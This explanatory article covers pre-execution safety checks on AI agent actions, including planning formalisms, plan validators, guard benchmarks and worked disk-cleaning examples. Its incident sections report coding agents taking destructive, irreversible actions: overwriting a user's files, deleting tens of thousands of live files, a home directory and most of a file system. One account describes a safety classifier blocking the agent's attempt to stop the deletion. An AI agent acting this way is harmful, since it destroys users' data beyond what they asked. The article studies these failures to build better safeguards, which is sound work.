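# Short-horizon checking of planned AI agent actions for safety before execution

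## What is checked, against what, and how far ahead

Short-horizon action checking is a safety technique in which a separate program works out what an AI agent's next few actions could lead to, and stops those that end in harm before the agent takes them. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database to pursue a goal that a person has set. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the security weaknesses of such systems, describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes, updates its picture of the state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses to continue. The check happens between selecting and executing. Dehghantanha argues that, from a security engineer's point of view, a language model is an untrusted generator of code, so something has to validate its output before a machine runs it.

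An accident in July 2025 shows why someone might want a safeguard that checks beyond the next command. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a coding assistant that Google had recently launched, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new sub-folder. The assistant could not rename a folder while working inside it, so it proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, the assistant carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. Attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed.

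The files were probably overwritten one after another. On many systems, a command that moves a file into a folder that does not exist renames the file instead. The next file sent to the same place takes the same name and replaces it. The first move would therefore have destroyed nothing, and each later move would have destroyed one file, though every command looked routine. A check that followed the moves two steps ahead could have caught the problem, but only if it knew that the folder was missing. A longer account in the AI Incident Database attributes the failure to a false picture of what was on the disk. A check that relied on the same false picture could have approved every move, even if it looked fifty steps ahead.

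### A disk-cleaning agent

A smaller case makes the terms precise. An agent has the job of freeing space on a disk. The disk holds a thesis, and a backup drive, not yet connected, holds a copy. (The case adapts one from Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, whose software robot cut disk use by deleting irreplaceable files.)

A *state* describes the world at one moment, here as a list of facts that are true or false. The three facts that matter are whether the thesis is on disk, whether it has a backup, and whether the backup drive is mounted, meaning connected so that programs can read and write it. At the start, the thesis is on disk and backed up, and the drive is not mounted.

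An *action model* describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The agent has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | Thesis on disk | Thesis gone from disk |
| Mount the drive | None | Drive mounted |
| Erase the drive | Drive mounted, backup on it | Thesis unbacked |
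| Archive the thesis | Thesis on disk, drive mounted | Thesis backed up |

Any fact that an action does not list stays as it was. This way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971. Most planning languages in use today descend from it.

The table also relies on the usual assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni list: the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, nothing except the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects in its description. The last assumption failed in the Gemini CLI accident when the folder did not appear, and after that the agent no longer knew what state it was in.

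A *harmful state* is a state that the safety rule forbids. For the disk-cleaning agent, it is "gone and unbacked", meaning the thesis is no longer on disk and no copy of it exists. Neither condition is harmful alone. An agent that deletes a backed-up thesis has done its job, and one that carelessly erases the backup while the thesis is still on disk can archive the thesis again. Once both conditions hold, no action in the table can repair the damage, because archiving needs a thesis on disk.

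A developer described a very similar state in a Reddit post, since deleted, which TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relayed in September 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was clearing out a test folder full of links to live working files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The developer kept the project in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the same clean-up destroyed Git's stored copies. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer retrieve their contents.

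A *plan* is the sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, written down before it takes them. The *horizon*, k, is the number of steps ahead that a check examines, where each step is one action. Suppose the plan is "mount, erase, delete". After the agent mounts the backup drive, the thesis is on disk and backed up. After it erases the drive, the thesis is on disk but has no backup. After it deletes the thesis, no copy remains. A check with k = 3 finds this harm, but a check with k = 2 stops after the drive is erased, when the rule still allows the state, and passes the plan.

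Even so, the check with k = 2 can be a *sound check*, meaning that if its model is right, it never passes anything that leads to a harmful state within the horizon. Soundness doesn't protect against the harm here, which lies more than two steps ahead, and it guarantees nothing if the model is wrong. A sound check can also be useless, since a program that refuses every action is sound.

A cautious check can produce *false alarms*, which are warnings about harm that could not occur. Suppose a check saves effort by recording which facts could become true, but not which of them could be true together. Within two steps, the agent could delete the thesis, or it could mount the backup drive and erase it. The check therefore warns that the thesis could be both gone and without a backup within two steps, even though that would take three actions. The check is still sound because it errs on the side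 of caution, but an operator who sees many such warnings will probably stop reading them.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Is it safe for the agent to go ahead?" can mean at least three things, and a check that settles one may not help with the others.

- **The plan question:** does this plan reach a harmful state within k steps?
- **The reachability question:** could any sequence of up to k steps, starting from here, reach a harmful state?
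- **The continuation question:** after this action, does some way of carrying on for k steps avoid every harmful state?

Let H be the set of harmful states, s₀ the current state and sⱼ the state after j actions. The plan question is whether the planned actions a₁, a₂, … lead to a state sⱼ in H for some j ≤ k. The reachability question is whether any executable actions a₁, …, aⱼ, with j ≤ k, lead to a state sⱼ in H. The continuation question is whether the proposed action can be followed by k further steps such that neither the state right after that action nor any state after it is in H. A "yes" is therefore bad news for the plan and reachability questions but good news for the continuation question.

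The choice between these three questions depends on how far the designer trusts the agent. A designer who asks only the plan question trusts the agent to do what it wrote down. A designer who does not trust the agent at all can ask the reachability question to find the worst it could do. A designer who relies on the continuation question assumes that the agent, or whatever overrides it, will take the safe way out when one exists.

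Suppose the disk-cleaning agent is at the start of its task, with k = 3 and a sensible plan: mount, archive, delete. The answer to the plan question is reassuring, because the thesis is safely backed up by the time it is gone from disk. The answer to the continuation question is also reassuring, because after mounting the drive the agent can archive the thesis and stop. The answer to the reachability question is alarming, because the agent could instead mount, erase and delete. The alarm is correct, since the harm could occur even though this plan doesn't lead to it. But no plan could change the answer, because the reachability question doesn't take the plan into account. A system that refused to proceed whenever harm was reachable within three steps would never let this agent begin.

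A check on the whole plan rejects the bad plan, "mount, erase, delete", before anything has happened. A check that applies the continuation question to each action in turn allows the mounting, and also the erasing, because the agent could still archive the thesis again. It rejects only the third step, because deletion would leave the thesis gone with no backup. This check meets its guarantee, since the agent never enters the harmful state, but the user now has one copy of the thesis instead of two.

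The continuation question is nearly trivial in this small world. Only the agent changes anything, and it can always stop, so every state that is not already harmful has at least one safe continuation, which is to do nothing. Doing nothing may not be safe when something else can also change the world. Suppose a scheduled job will wipe the backup drive at the next step, whatever the agent does. The one-action plan "delete" still ends in a state that the rule allows, so a check that stops at the end of the plan will pass it. But no safe continuation exists after the deletion, because the drive is about to be wiped and there is no longer a thesis to archive. The agent has reached a dead end, a state that is not yet harmful but in which harm is unavoidable.

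### One-step checks and delayed harm

A *one-step check* judges only the proposed action in the current state, without following its later consequences. Most permission rules for agents work this way, including lists of approved commands, off-limits folders, and prompts that ask the user to confirm before a deletion. The paper on SafePred, a guard built on language models, calls such checks reactive and contrasts them with predictive ones.

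Suppose the disk-cleaning agent follows a reasonable-looking rule that it may delete a file only if the file has a backup. The agent deletes the thesis, which has a backup, then mounts the backup drive and erases it. The rule permits all three actions, but the thesis is now lost. Whoever wrote the rule thought of deletion as the dangerous action and included no clause about erasing drives. They could add one, but the harm arises whenever the original is deleted and no backup remains, so they would have to foresee every action that could bring about the last of those conditions. That is easy when the agent has only four possible actions, but hopeless when it has a full command line.

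A better one-step check would drop the list of rules, apply the action model to the proposed action, and compare the resulting state with the harmful one. It would refuse the final erasure, so a one-step check can prevent delayed harm. If the action model is right, the state is fully known, and the agent can always stop safely, checking the immediate result of each action is enough to keep the agent out of the harmful state. However, this check cannot detect a dead end before the agent enters it. It also tends to intervene late, after the agent has used up its safety margin, as with the erased backup.

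Actual permission systems are often much cruder than this. Two reported losses had an earlier step that looked entirely innocent:

- In a case from November 2025 that Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts, Claude Code had at some point created a folder named "~" by mistake. Later it tried to clean the folder up. The command line reads an unquoted "~" as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the clean-up deleted that instead.
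- In April 2026, according to yurukusa's *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, the same agent moved files into a sub-folder and then deleted the folder that contained it, which destroyed 1,500 files.

Both accounts come from sources that offer protection against such accidents (Docker is a software vendor, and yurukusa writes protective tools), and both trace back to user complaints on GitHub. The sequences are simple enough to be believable. In each, the last command was the destructive one. A check with access to the full state of the disk could have stopped it, but the command alone would have looked like an agent tidying up a folder.

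Checking only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. According to *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a post on the personal security blog The CyberSec Guru, most guardrails for agents scan the literal text of a command and never work out what it will become when it runs. The post concerns the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru that lost roughly 15% of its archival records in July 2026. Claude Code had set out to clear a cache, and its command, as written, appeared to do that. But the command contained a placeholder for the cache folder's name, and the command line replaced the placeholder with nothing before the deletion began, so the target became the entire file system.

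The deletion ran for about four minutes. According to the blog, the agent noticed that files were vanishing and tried to kill the process, but a safety classifier blocked it twice, apparently because it classified stopping a running process as interference with the user's work. Killing a process does look suspicious in isolation, but letting this one run would have destroyed more files, so comparing the two outcomes would have given no reason to block it. The story rests on one blog and the user's own report, so the details may not be reliable. Still, it is plausible that a check without look-ahead can block an action that would limit damage as easily as it can allow one that causes damage.

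### Why each extra step costs more

Checking far ahead is difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with each step. From the starting state, the disk-cleaning agent can take only two actions, delete or mount. It can carry out 5 sequences of two actions, 15 of three, 40 of four, 104 of five and 12,550 of ten. Three of the 15 three-step sequences end in harm, and a person could find them by hand. Real agents choose among far more than this agent's four actions. With twenty available at every step, there are 3.2 million sequences of five actions and about ten trillion of ten.

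Many of those sequences lead to the same state, so a check can save work by recording which states it has already examined. This helps a lot in the thesis example, where the agent can reach only six distinct states. It helps less in larger worlds, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of conceivable states. Thirty files, each of which may or may not be on disk and may or may not have a backup, plus one drive that may or may not be mounted, make 2⁶¹ combinations, which is more than two billion billion. The agent could not reach all of them in a few steps, and this is the main practical argument for keeping k small. With no limit on k, the reachability question becomes the general problem of whether any plan exists, with the harmful state as the goal. For STRIPS-style action models, that problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a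 time that grows only moderately with the size of the description. Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent prove each action harmless in a general logic of time. They found the idea elegant but rejected it as computationally intractable.

The three questions require different amounts of checking. To show that no harm is reachable, a check has to rule out harm in every sequence within the horizon. To show that a safe continuation exists, it has to find only one, which may happen on the first try, but to show that none exists it has to eliminate every candidate. Checking the agent's plan takes far less computation than either because the check follows a single sequence, which requires one state update per step in a world with predictable effects. However, the result covers only the actions the agent wrote down, and it stops applying as soon as the agent does something else.

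## Testing a written plan against harm rules

Checking a written plan may take little computation, but it requires a precise definition of harm. Weld and Etzioni offered two kinds of rule, *dont-disturb* and *restore*. Both compare the world the plan would produce with the world when the user gave the command.

A dont-disturb rule names a condition, C, that no action may break. Let W₀ describe the starting state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions. The condition can contain variables, such as "file f", and θ stands for one way of filling them in. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

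if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the statement on the right true. If condition C held for a particular file at the start, it must hold for that file after every action. For the disk-cleaning agent, C is "on disk or backed up", the negation of the harmful state "gone and unbacked". Because it contains a variable, a single rule covers every file that existed when the task began.

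A dont-disturb rule forbids the agent from creating new violations but doesn't require it to repair old ones. If the rule is that nobody else can read a certain user's files, and one of them is already readable, the agent can leave that file as it is. Dont-disturb rules therefore never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Rules that require a condition to hold over some period can contradict each other, and as Weld and Etzioni point out, no procedure can always tell whether they do. However, a dont-disturb rule can leave new things unprotected. A report that the agent wrote ten minutes ago was neither on disk nor backed up at the start, so the agent may delete it without breaking a dont-disturb rule that files must be on disk or backed up.

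A restore rule is weaker. The condition has to hold again only when the plan is finished, and it gives way to the user's goal, G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

For example, an agent that searches compressed mail files can uncompress them as long as it compresses them again afterwards. It can leave a file uncompressed if the user asked for it that way.

The ranking comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which not injuring people comes before obeying them. If an agent can free disk space only by deleting irreplaceable files, Weld and Etzioni want it to refuse, so dont-disturb overrides the goal. The goal in turn overrides tidiness, such as not leaving a file uncompressed, because the user presumably cares more about a direct order.

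The two rules also work well together. Dont-disturb alone would let the agent erase the backup while the thesis is still on disk. Adding restore("backed up") would require the agent to back up the thesis again before finishing, unless the user had asked for the backup to be deleted.

### Testing each action as it joins the plan

Weld and Etzioni put the check inside a planner, a program that builds a plan one action at a time. Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb rule. A function called *violation* takes an effect and a rule and returns the condition under which the effect would break the rule. For example, if the rule is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the rule breaks exactly when Q is also false, so the function returns "not Q". It returns "false" if the effect can never break the rule and "true" if it always does.

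For the rule "on disk or backed up", the disk-cleaning agent's four actions give these results:

| Action | Effect | Breaks the rule when |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | Thesis gone from disk | It has no backup |
| Mount the drive | Drive mounted | Never |
| Erase the drive | Thesis unbacked | It is gone from disk |
| Archive the thesis | Thesis backed up | Never |

The permission rule "delete a file only if it has a backup" failed because it didn't cover erasing drives. With a harm rule, the rule writer describes the state that must not occur and doesn't have to name any action. The test uses the action model to work out when each action would cause that state.

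The test is also fast. Each call takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts that the action changes and c is the number of terms in the rule. Checking an action with ten effects against a rule with twenty terms takes about 200 comparisons, regardless of how many states the world has.

If the function returns anything other than "false", the action is a threat, and the planner has four ways to respond:

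- It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start. Deleting a scratch file that the agent created itself is harmless in this sense, because the file didn't exist when the task began.
- It can *confront* the threat if the effect occurs only under some condition. Suppose that clearing a test folder destroys live files only when the folder contains links to them. The planner can add the action along with a new subgoal, which is to remove the links first.
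- It can *evade* the threat by making sure that the condition returned by the function is false once the action has run. For the deletion, this means making sure that a backup exists.
- Otherwise it has to *refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the user wants the thesis off the disk and the old contents wiped from the backup drive. When the planner considers the deletion, the test returns "it has no backup". The planner can't disavow this threat, since the thesis was on disk at the start, or confront it, since the deletion has no condition attached. It can evade the threat, because a backup exists. But if the plan erases the drive before deleting the thesis, that backup is lost, so the planner has to insert another archiving step. The result is the safe plan "mount, erase, archive, delete".

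Suppose the planner instead tries to erase the drive after the deletion. The test on the erasure returns "it is gone from disk", and no action can put the thesis back, so the planner rejects that order. It also rejects the dangerous plan, "mount, erase, delete".

As printed, the disavow response seems slightly too lenient. If the thesis starts out only on the backup drive and a fifth action lets the agent copy it back to disk, the agent could copy it, erase the drive and then delete the copy. The planner is allowed to disavow the deletion because the thesis wasn't on disk at the start either, even though the thesis is now lost. An easy fix is to let the planner disavow a threat only if the whole rule was already broken at the start.

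The planner handles restore rules in two phases. It first finds a safe plan that reaches the goal, then tries to add clean-up steps, dropping any it can't achieve. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided, because the planner doesn't reconsider how it reached the goal. Weld and Etzioni report that this didn't happen in the cases they looked at, probably because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

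The analysis covers running time and doesn't measure how much harm the method prevents. It also doesn't settle how the rules affect the search for a plan. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

The method again assumes complete information, deterministic effects and no outside changes. It is especially easy to leave an effect out of an action's description. If the description of "delete the folder" doesn't mention the files inside, the test will not detect a threat to them.

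### Plan validators

An agent built on a language model usually writes its own plan, so the check has to work from outside on a finished text. A *plan validator* is a program that does this. It takes an action model, a starting state, a goal and a plan, normally in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard language for planning problems. In PDDL, erasing the backup drive looks like this:

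```
(:action erase-drive
  :precondition (and (mounted drive) (backed-up thesis))
  :effect (not (backed-up thesis)))
```

The validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, the validator applies its effects. If they don't, it stops and reports the step and the condition that failed. At the end, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. The usual choice of validator is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004).

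A validator with no harm rule will approve "mount, erase, delete" because every precondition holds and the disk has more free space at the end. The designer has to add a harm rule, for instance a condition that every state along the way must satisfy. If that condition is "on disk or backed up", the validator reports a failure at step three. The three actions and the states they produce form a *counterexample trace*, a sequence ending in harm that the check returns as evidence, so that anyone who doubts the verdict can follow the steps.

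The validator's code can also be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) argue that VAL's code is so heavily optimised for speed that it is sometimes hard to see how it relates to the official meaning of PDDL, so VAL may check something slightly different from what the language defines. One remedy is to write the validator in a system that can also prove it correct. For agents, though, a missing harm rule is probably a more common problem than a validator bug.

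### Counting dangers in plans by language models

DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot tasks, is the largest test so far of how often language models write plans that a validator with harm rules would reject. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It could leave the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal. A filter that looked only at the instruction would not flag either plan, because the instruction is harmless.

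DESPITE adds a danger counter, d, to the action model. The counter starts at zero and goes up when an action with a danger condition runs in a state where that condition holds. For example, putting a knife on the table raises d only if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with d no higher than a set limit, which is zero in DESPITE. The verdict requires no judgement by a person or another language model, so it is the same every time.

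In the disk-cleaning example, deletion would raise d when the thesis has no backup, and erasing the drive would raise d when the thesis is gone from disk. Weld and Etzioni's test derives these same conditions, but in DESPITE someone has to write them down for each action, and the check will miss a danger if they forget one. The counter is more flexible, though, because an action such as mopping up a spill could lower it. Allowing this would make the check closer to a restore rule, since a plan could do harm and make up for it before the end.

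Zhang and colleagues gave 23 models the action model, the starting state and the goal. This input included the relevant facts, such as the child near the table, but not the danger conditions. The main comparison used 1,044 tasks that an earlier panel of seven models had found difficult. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of these tasks, but its plan was dangerous on about 28%. Among the five models that solved more than 90% of the tasks, the share of working plans that were also safe ranged from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

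Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. To measure the two abilities separately, the study ran each plan with every unmet precondition set to true and recorded whether the plan would have triggered a danger. Among 18 open-source models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger in 71% to 81% of their plans, but their developers have published too little about the models' training to explain why.

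When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, GPT-5 mini's safety rate fell by 22.9 percentage points, though it still produced working plans almost every time. A real agent with a command line has far more than 64 irrelevant actions to choose from.

The main comparison uses deliberately hard tasks, but two large models outside the original study still produced safe, working plans for only 60% and 64% of a sample of the easier ones. The researchers accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The most important caveat is that nobody told the models what counted as dangerous, so the results show that models often fail to infer a danger from the facts, not that they ignore rules an operator has written down. The results are still a good argument for a separate check, since being good at planning evidently doesn't make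 a model good at planning safely.

DESPITE also suggests that harm rules are hard to write automatically. A language model turned injury records, household tasks and a database of social norms into 33,728 candidate tasks with danger conditions. Automated tests removed 46% of them. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the rest, including more than half of those derived from social norms, because the logic was questionable, the danger specification was incomplete or the setting was implausible.

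### Putting the check in front of the agent

A guard has to prevent harm without blocking other actions. In *VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026), a language model proposes actions and a symbolic checker verifies them against constraints such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint.

A checker that blocks every violation of a list of constraints will score zero violations on that list, so the success rate is more informative. It shows that the agents could still do most of their work. When language models verified their own actions, performance fell by 41%, mostly because the models made mistakes about time or arithmetic. Guardrails made of model-generated code reached only 15.4%.

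*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a logic checker for household robot plans. The checker returns an explanation of each fault to the language model, which then revises the plan. The robots took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions, and the plans needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction.

*Guardian Angels in the Wild*, which covers agents that control devices such as insulin pumps, limits how many times the model can try to repair its plan and then escalates to a fail-safe. Without a limit, the agent could keep revising its plan and the checker could keep rejecting it indefinitely while a patient waits.

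Checking preconditions alone catches a fair number of mistakes. *SAGE* (2026) describes a guard that tests each step against a symbolic state just before a robot executes it. On 38 tasks with four models, the guard blocked 206 invalid actions, such as putting an object into a closed container. The share of successful steps rose by about 11 percentage points for a planner with no other structure, but the gains for more structured planners were smaller and not statistically significant.

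Checks like these rely on a simulated state, which may not match the real one. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) addresses this by having a web agent check the page before and after each small action. For example, the agent confirms that there is a username box before it types a username, and that the box contains the right text afterwards. A check like this after the first command would probably have prevented the Gemini CLI accident, because the agent would have noticed that its new folder didn't exist. But the agent uses a language model to read the page, so it can still misread it.

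### Checking a plan before it is finished

The validator usually runs after the model has finished writing. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) runs VAL earlier, while a reasoning model is still working. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in text before it answers. The system detects words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of direction. At each of these points, it pauses the model, saves its state and prompts it, on a separate branch, to write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far.

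If VAL finds the plan valid, the system stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan is valid so far but incomplete, the model continues. If a step is invalid, the system inserts VAL's report into the reasoning, including the action that failed and the requirement it broke. If the same fault appears at three checkpoints in a row, the system prompts the model to rethink its whole approach.

One reason to intervene this early is that reasoning models often miss their own mistakes. On average, they revised an invalid draft less than 37% of the time. The other is that they abandon good plans. In one set of problems, 84.4% of the largest model's failures came after it had reached a valid plan.

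Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek model on 500 standard planning problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| When VAL's feedback arrives | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| After a finished plan, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| During the reasoning | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Both | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

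Combining checks during and after the reasoning works best for all three model sizes, and uses fewer tokens than checking only afterwards. Checking only during the reasoning isn't clearly better than checking only afterwards, and is worse for the middle-sized model. The side branch sometimes misreports the model's reasoning (its reports matched human annotations at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints), but these errors can't make the system return an invalid plan, because it returns only a plan that VAL has approved.

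In the standard problems, an "unsafe" plan is mostly one with an unmet precondition, such as moving a block that has another block on top of it, so these figures don't show a reduction in harm. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that uses no language model, solved all 500 problems. The method makes more sense where a validator exists but a ready-made planner doesn't. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, it raised the middle model's success rate from 20% to 59%, or to 69% when combined with later checks, but used several times as many tokens.

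### Actions that hide other actions

A validator can only check the steps it is given. Suppose a robot must never enter a construction area, and its plan is a single action, "go to the hall". The plan doesn't mention the construction area, so it passes a check of its text. But the shortest route to the hall may go through that area. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by expanding each action into the movements it involves before checking the plan.

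The method needs a map, given as a graph of regions and their connections, and an *action contract*, which lists the routes and side effects each action may produce. If "inspect the sensor" makes the robot drive to the sensor first, the contract has to include the drive. The safety rule is written as a monitor, a small program that reads events one by one and raises an alarm when an event breaks the rule. Because the monitor keeps track of earlier events, it can handle a rule such as "enter this area only after visiting the checkpoint".

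The program then searches combinations of the robot's region, the monitor's state and the number of plan actions completed. With V regions, Q monitor states and m actions, there are at most V × Q × (m + 1) combinations. For 100 regions, two monitor states and a five-action plan, the maximum is 1,200, which a computer can search almost instantly. If no permitted route triggers the monitor, the program certifies the plan. If one does, the program returns it as a counterexample trace. If the operator can also control which route the robot takes, the program looks for the most efficient safe route.

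Checking only the route the robot would normally choose is not enough. In one test case, two routes to the destination are equally short, but only one is safe. The robot would normally take the safe one, but its navigation software could choose the other, so the program is right not to certify the plan.

Das and colleagues first tried the expansion on 28 cases of their own design. It exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected the two openly unsafe ones. Because they built the 12 cases to contain the flaw, this shows that the method works but not how common the flaw is. In a second, more realistic test, a language-model planner called SPINE wrote 14 plans, and RoboGuard, an existing guard for robots, checked them with and without the expansion. Four plans led through the construction area. Without the expansion, RoboGuard caught two and missed two, although it had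 the correct rule in all four cases. Five safe plans passed. The remaining five got no verdict because SPINE wrote its "inspect" actions in a format that RoboGuard couldn't read. Fourteen plans are too few to estimate a rate, but a format mismatch between agent and guard could be a serious problem in practice.

In 90 tests on 30 artificial maps with a forbidden region on the shortest route, the search for safe detours found a safe alternative 72 times. In the other 18 tests, no safe route existed within the allowed length. The median time was about two milliseconds, even on the largest maps with the longest permitted detours. However, a much simpler method gave the same answer in all 90 tests by deleting the forbidden region from the map and finding the shortest remaining path. The more complex search is worth using only for rules that depend on what happened earlier, or when someone needs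 to know that every permitted route is safe.

The certificate can be invalid if the map is missing a connection or the contract omits a side effect. A safe detour protects people only if the robot follows it. All the tests ran on fixed maps in software, without a physical robot.

A single computer command can also stand for many steps. "Delete the test folder" stands for one deletion per file and, if the program follows links, for deletions in other folders too. In the Mythic Society accident, a command meant to clear a cache deleted a file system because a placeholder expanded to nothing. To check such a command properly, a guard would need a contract that says what the command can expand into on that particular machine. The check is also harder because, when a single action can expand in several ways, even a fixed plan stands for many possible sequences. Checking the plan then begins to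 resemble working out everything the agent could reach.

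## How planning graphs rule out harm within a few steps

A planning graph leaves out some information to make it manageable to work out everything an agent could reach. It lists the individual facts that could be true after each step, rather than whole states, and marks pairs of facts that cannot be true together. For example, thirty files and a drive described by 61 yes-or-no facts have more than two billion billion possible combinations, but each layer of facts in the graph has at most 122 entries (every fact and its opposite) and 7,381 pairs.

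*Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) describes planning graphs as part of Graphplan, a program that finds a plan with the fewest possible time steps. The paper isn't about safety, but giving Graphplan a harmful state as its goal turns it into a test of reachability, which is whether any sequence of actions could end in harm. Any plan it finds is a way of causing that harm, and if it proves that no plan exists, the agent can't cause it.

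### Building the graph

A planning graph alternates between layers of facts and layers of actions. Fact layer 0 lists what is true now. The next layer contains every action whose preconditions are all in fact layer 0, and fact layer 1 contains everything those actions could make true. The program repeats this for as many layers as needed.

Each action layer also contains a *no-op*, a dummy action that carries a fact forward unchanged, for every fact in the layer before. A fact that enters the graph therefore stays in every later layer, even if some action could remove it. The graph includes the results of alternative actions together, so if the agent could delete a file or leave it alone, the next layer contains both "on disk" and "gone".

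On its own, this would make almost everything look possible, so Graphplan also marks *mutexes*, which are pairs of actions or facts that cannot occur together at a given layer. Two actions are mutex in either of these cases:

- **Interference:** one action removes a fact that the other needs or produces.
- **Competing needs:** a precondition of one action is mutex with a precondition of the other in the preceding fact layer.

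Two facts are mutex if every way of producing one is mutex with every way of producing the other. Graphplan also leaves an action out of a layer if two of its preconditions are mutex.

Applying these rules can reveal constraints that nobody wrote down. In Blum and Furst's example, a rocket starts in London and can fly to Paris. Flying removes the fact "rocket in London", so it interferes with the no-op that would preserve that fact. One step later, "rocket in London" and "rocket in Paris" are therefore mutex. At the step after that, loading one item in London and loading another in Paris have competing needs, because the rocket can't be in both cities. The program has derived the constraint that a rocket is in one place at a time from the description of flying and the rocket's single starting place.

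A mutex can also disappear. "Cargo in the rocket" and "rocket in Paris" are mutex after one step because the agent has had time to load or fly but not both. After two steps, they are no longer mutex.

The original Graphplan tracked only facts that become true, which is awkward for a safety check because harm is often the loss of something. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) solves this by adding the opposite fact to the next layer whenever an action removes a fact, and by always treating a fact and its opposite as mutex. "Gone" and "unbacked" can then appear in the graph like any other fact.

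The graph stays fairly small because it never combines facts into whole states. Suppose there are n objects and m types of action, and each type has at most r blanks to fill in ("move file x to folder y" has two). An action layer then has at most about m × nʳ entries, not counting no-ops. Blum and Furst prove that the graph's size and the time needed to build it grow polynomially with the number of objects, action types and layers if r is fixed.

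Even polynomial growth can require a lot of computation. Ten commands with two blanks each, applied to 100 files and folders, give up to 100,000 entries per action layer. With three blanks each, the limit is ten million, and the program has to compare those entries in pairs. Blum and Furst suggest first working backwards from the goal to discard irrelevant starting facts. A guard could work backwards from a harmful state in the same way and ignore most of the disk.

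### The disk-cleaning agent, layer by layer

At the start, the thesis is on disk and backed up, and the backup drive is not mounted. The harmful state is "gone and unbacked", meaning the thesis is no longer on disk and has no backup. The table shows what each layer of the planning graph adds, leaving out the no-ops.

| Fact layer | New actions leading to it | New facts | Mutex pairs of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
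| 0 | None | On disk, backed up, unmounted | None |
| 1 | Delete, mount | Gone, mounted | On disk and gone; mounted and unmounted |
| 2 | Erase, archive | Unbacked | The two above; backed up and unbacked; unbacked and unmounted |
| 3 | None | None | The same four |

"Unbacked" doesn't appear in layer 1 because the agent can't erase the drive before mounting it. Harm is therefore impossible by that layer, and the check can stop without a search.

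Erasing the drive becomes possible in the second action layer, so "unbacked" joins "gone" in fact layer 2. The two facts aren't mutex. Deleting the thesis and erasing the drive don't interfere, since neither removes anything the other needs or produces. Their preconditions are also compatible, because the thesis can be on disk while the drive is mounted and holds a backup. The check can no longer rule out harm, so Graphplan starts searching for a plan.

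The search runs backwards from the last layer. For each goal fact, Graphplan picks an action that produces it and isn't mutex with the actions already picked. The preconditions of those actions become the goals for the previous layer. If no such action exists, Graphplan goes back and tries a different choice.

Only erasing the drive can produce "unbacked". "Gone" can come from deleting the thesis in the second action layer, or from a no-op if the thesis was already gone. Suppose the search picks the no-op. The goals at layer 1 are then "gone", "mounted" and "backed up". Deleting the thesis produces "gone", mounting the drive produces "mounted", and another no-op preserves "backed up". These actions don't interfere with each other, and their preconditions are all true at the start. The search therefore returns a counterexample trace in which the agent deletes the thesis and mounts the drive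 in the first step, then erases the drive in the second.

The trace has three actions but only two layers because deleting the thesis and mounting the drive are independent. They can share a layer, and the agent can take them in either order with the same result. If the search had placed the deletion in the second layer, it would have returned "mount, then delete and erase". Together, the two traces cover all three dangerous three-action sequences.

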